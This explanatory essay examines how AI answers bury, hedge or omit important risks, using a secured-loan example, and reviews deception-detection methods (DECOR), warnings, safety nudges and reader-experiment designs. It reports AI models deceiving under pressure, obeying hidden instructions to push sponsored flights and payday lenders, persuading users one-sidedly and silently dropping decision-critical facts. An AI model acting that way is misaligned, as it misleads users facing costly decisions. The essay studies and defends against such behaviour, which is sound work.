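Asking debt advisers who have seen what happens to borrowers is probably a better way to estimate a risk's importance than counting how many people change their minds when an answer states it prominently, which is 20 in every 100 in the loan example. Counting would give a high weight to any frightening risk, however unlikely, and a low weight to a serious one that people tend to dismiss. A lender would have a reason to rate repossession lower than the advisers would.

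Three broad levels are easier to defend than a full ranking. *All Claims Are Equal* also tried giving each claim slightly less weight than the one ranked above it, but calls the underlying assumption strong and usually untrue. Advisers would probably agree that repossession matters more than the valuation date, but they might disagree about whether arrangement fees matter more than the length of the loan.

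Asking a language model to judge prominence is risky too. *LLMAdBench* (2026) compared human and AI preferences about where to put advertisements in AI answers. Nearly all the leading models gave their highest overall rating to the end of the answer, whether or not the advertisement had a label. For unlabelled advertisements, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the end 0.688 of its preference, compared with 0.281 among human readers. Preference doesn't directly measure prominence, since people may like a position because it is easy to ignore. But the gap is wide enough that a model's view of the last line shouldn't replace a reader's.

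### What DECOR detects

To audit an answer, DECOR first uses a language model to split the material the assistant was given into single facts and rate the importance of each. The model then scores from 0 to 1 how much the answer manipulates each fact in each of McCornack's four categories, which are quantity, quality, relation and manner. Finally, DECOR averages the four scores for each fact, then averages across facts, weighted by importance. A higher score means a more deceptive answer.

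Cai and colleagues tested DECOR on 600 answers to scenarios that pressure a model to deceive, such as one in which a financial adviser is pushed to misrepresent a risk. Two experts had labelled each answer as deceptive or honest. With GPT-4o doing the audit, DECOR achieved an AUROC of 0.935, which is the chance that it would rate a random deceptive answer as more deceptive than a random honest one. Asking GPT-4o directly whether an answer was deceptive achieved 0.899, and the strongest rival method achieved 0.931. Removing the importance weights lowered DECOR's result to 0.910. On 47 longer conversations it scored only 0.654, although several rivals scored below 0.5, the expected result of guessing.

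These results show that splitting an answer into facts helps, but in the scenarios tested, the prompt contained the facts a deceiver would want to hide. The borrower's question doesn't mention repossession, so DECOR would have no such fact to check unless someone gave it the same list of important risks that the simple check needs.

With that list, DECOR would probably detect the vague hedge. Suppose the list contains the lower rate (importance 2), repossession (3) and arrangement fees (1). If the auditor gives the hedge the maximum for both quantity and manner on repossession, and zero for everything else, that fact averages 0.5 and the whole answer scores 3 × 0.5/6 = 0.25. An answer that left out repossession entirely would break only the expectation of quantity, and would score 0.125. The hedge would look twice as deceptive as saying nothing, although it tells the borrower slightly more.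 The score may be a fair measure of the answer's honesty, but it doesn't measure how much she learns.

A plain sentence about repossession at the end of ten paragraphs could get through. The rules for quantity cover one-sided emphasis, so an auditor might object, but no rule mentions position or size. In a similar case that DECOR missed, a salesperson admitted that a product wasn't made for sensitive skin, then steered a customer with sensitive skin towards it anyway. The experts labelled the answer deceptive, but DECOR gave it zero on every fact. The answer stated the drawback, but DECOR didn't detect how little it affected the advice.

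### An experiment on readers

No published trial of AI answers seems to have measured how people's decisions differ when a risk is buried, stated prominently or left out. The nearest study is probably Todkar's survey, which recorded no decisions. It kept each disclaimer's wording the same wherever it appeared, but the finance disclaimer named no risk and stated only that the text was general information, not financial advice. Participants also had to rate how much the disclaimer had influenced them after each paragraph, which would have taught them to look for one.

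A better experiment would randomly give each participant one of four versions of the same advice:

- no mention of repossession
- the plain repossession sentence right after the verdict
- the same sentence in the last line
- the vague hedge in the last line

Because the second and third versions use identical words, any difference between them comes from position. The difference between the last two shows the added effect of the vague wording. Each of the two late versions would have its own G, the share of the effect on readers of omitting the warning that remains when the warning is buried.

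An experiment could have participants choose between two pretend loans, with a small chance of losing a real cash bonus under the cheaper one, since researchers couldn't ask them to risk their homes. Participants would need to be free to stop reading whenever they liked. The researchers should also keep the inattentive participants that survey researchers normally remove, since a warning in the last line is most likely to fail with them. They would have to wait until after the decision to ask whether people saw the risk.

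The sample would need to be large, because G is a ratio of two differences and each share is uncertain. For shares O, P and T, the standard error is approximately

SE(G) = √[Var(T) + G² × Var(O) + (1 − G)² × Var(P)] / (O − P)

The variance of each share s is s(1 − s)/n, where n is the number of people who saw that version. With 1,000 people per version and shares of 60%, 40% and 56%, G is 0.8. The variances are 0.000240 for O and P and 0.000246 for T. The sum under the square root is 0.000246 + 0.64 × 0.000240 + 0.04 × 0.000240 = 0.000410, and its square root is 0.0202. Dividing that by the gap of 0.20 gives a standard error of about 0.10.

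The 95% interval for G would therefore run from about 0.6 to 1.0. That would rule out the hedge working as well as a prominent warning, but would barely distinguish it from no warning. Compared directly, the two shares, 60% and 56%, differ by 1.8 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96. Halving the standard error of G would take four times as many people, or 4,000 per version. If the prominent warning deterred only 10 people in 100 instead of 20, the standard error would roughly double, so a pilot study should first check that the warning has a real effect in the best position.

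### Warnings about the AI

Several remedies leave the answer unchanged and make the reader more careful. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, asked whether specific messages about AI's risks work better than the usual disclaimer. They randomly assigned 500 American adults to five groups. One group saw only "AI can make mistakes" at the bottom of a simulated chat. The other four groups first read a series of cards, each describing one risk with an example conversation. The cards covered either general or health risks, with or without an explanation of how the software produces them. Everyone then viewed the same five health conversations.

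People who had read the cards trusted AI less for health information, at 2.73 on a five-point scale compared with 3.13, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations. Health-specific cards lowered trust more than general ones. But the cards didn't make people more confident overall about when to rely on AI (3.85 compared with 3.97, which could be chance), and only participants who already understood AI well gained confidence. In written comments, many promised to verify important information but rarely said what they would check or how.

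This suggests that a good warning should say what to do about the risk. Zhou and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of 127 papers in which fear-based messages worked better when they explained how to respond. The prominent loan answer does some of this by tying the loan to a steady income and to giving up the credit cards. The test conditions also favored the warning cards, since each stayed on screen for at least five seconds and participants had to rate its importance, which ordinary disclaimers don't require.

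Warnings during a chat can point out problems in a particular answer. For *Safety Nudges* (2026), Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues built a browser extension that sends each chatbot answer to another company's model and puts a small label under the answer with the number of problems found. Clicking the label opens an explanation. The extension ran for two weeks with 45 frequent chatbot users, who saw the labels only in the second week.

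Afterwards, 44 of the 45 agreed that the extension had made them more aware of possible harms. Their behaviour changed less: they asked for sources, checked facts or challenged the chatbot after 10.8% of flagged answers, compared with 8.7% when the flags were hidden, and the difference wasn't statistically significant across participants. They also reported seeking alternative viewpoints less often in the second week, perhaps because they were relying on the extension to check for them.

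One participant felt more comfortable trusting answers without a flag. That reliance could harm the borrower, because the extension checks for 14 kinds of problem, including overconfidence and flattery, but not for a missing or buried risk. If it put "No issues detected" under the hedged loan answer, she would have another reason to sign.

A warning about one-sided answers is more relevant to the problem of buried risks. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans, who discussed political issues with a chatbot instructed to change their minds. Some first read a short warning that these systems can have motives beyond accuracy and may emphasise one side of an issue. The warning reduced the chatbot's influence by 48.1%, plus or minus about 11 percentage points, without significantly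 reducing trust in AI in general. Also telling people which side the chatbot would argue made no clear difference.

This is a much better result than Salvi and colleagues got in the ebook experiment, where 83% of the persuasive effect remained despite a warning and labels. The two studies used different warnings, topics and outcomes, so it isn't clear which difference matters. In the political experiments the chatbot usually argued against what the participant already believed, so a participant who grew suspicious could fall back on her own opinion. The borrower has no opposing view about secured loans. She might suspect that the answer is one-sided but be unable to guess what is missing. Orchinik and Rand warn that the effect may differ in other domains, and the work hasn't yet been peer reviewed.

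### Changing the answer

A reader can also ask for a neutral comparison before a recommendation. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, gave 12 language models hidden instructions to favour certain airlines. The sponsored flight cost $1,200 to $1,500, and another on a similar schedule cost $500 to $700. Ten open models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time. When the user asked for a neutral comparison table followed by the cheapest acceptable flight, the rate fell to 1.0%. For GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, it fell from 53% to zero.

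The table may account for only part of the drop, since the request also told the model how to choose. Asking the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, without a table, also reduced the rate, to 2.4% among the open models and 6.5% for the other two. Price is also an obvious thing to compare. A table of loans would help the borrower if it had a row for what she could lose, but she would have to know to ask for that row, or the model would have to add it.

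Maier and colleagues don't expect the method to protect people in financial trouble. They argue that these people can't shop around, so the developer has to fix the problem. In another of their tests, a user described money problems to an assistant whose hidden instructions promoted payday lenders, which offer small, expensive, short-term loans. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mentioned those lenders or their type of loan in all 200 answers, and the open models did so in 95.8% of theirs. No readers took part in any of these tests, so they don't show what people would decide.

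When a risk appears next to the advice, the reader doesn't have to reach the last line, click a label or know what to request to find it. No experiment described here compares this position with the last line of a chat answer, so the case for it rests on the evidence about what people read, what they notice and how much weight they give it. It should be most reliable in long answers. In a short one, a plain sentence at the end might work nearly as well or better.

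*Remembered as Brief* (2026) suggests how a developer could do it. It tested assistants that store facts and preferences about a user, and found that five models silently left out decision-critical facts at rates between 0.07 and 0.49. Much of the missing content came back when the assistant first decided which points it had to make and then applied the user's profile. For the loan, the assistant would put repossession on the list of required points, write the verdict around it, and only then shorten the rest to suit someone who likes brief answers. This keeps the risk in the answer despite the request for brevity, but a model could still put a required point in the last line, so the list would also have to specify where each point goes.

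### The costs of more warnings

Any remedy that adds warnings risks adding too many. If a developer added up the points in the prominence score, five trivial warnings at the top of an answer would earn 5 points, while a warning about repossession alone would earn only 3. Scoring each answer by its least prominent risk of importance 3 would remove the incentive to add trivial warnings. The hedged loan answer would then score 0.10 however many minor cautions it contained. The developer would also need to penalize trivial warnings, because this method doesn't count them and readers still have to get past them.

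People pay less attention to warnings as they see more of them. The extension in *Safety Nudges* flagged 43.9% of answers in the second week, and participants found a third of the visible flags unhelpful when they rated them. Of the flags for excessive reliance on health or legal advice, 80% were rated helpful, but most people disliked flags about chatbots sounding human. An assistant that warned prominently only about decisions such as taking a secured loan would probably keep readers' attention for longer.

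A prominent warning doesn't have to make an answer longer. The prominent loan answer has 53 words and the hedged one has 70, because the plain warning replaces some of the selling. But an answer about major surgery might have six risks of importance 3, and each one pushes the others further from the advice. The writer then has to choose which to put first, or send the reader to a fuller list and accept that many people won't open it.

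A prominent warning also deters some people with steady incomes, who will go on paying card rates. Stating the conditions under which the loan makes sense should reduce that number. But every lost borrower counts as a success under the G measure, so an experiment would also need to record whether those who decline the loan are the people most likely to miss payments.

Someone still has to decide which risks get a 3, and a company that sells loans could give repossession a 2 without writing anything false. Publishing the list would let debt charities and regulators object before anyone borrows. Otherwise, they would have to work out the company's priorities from thousands of answers.
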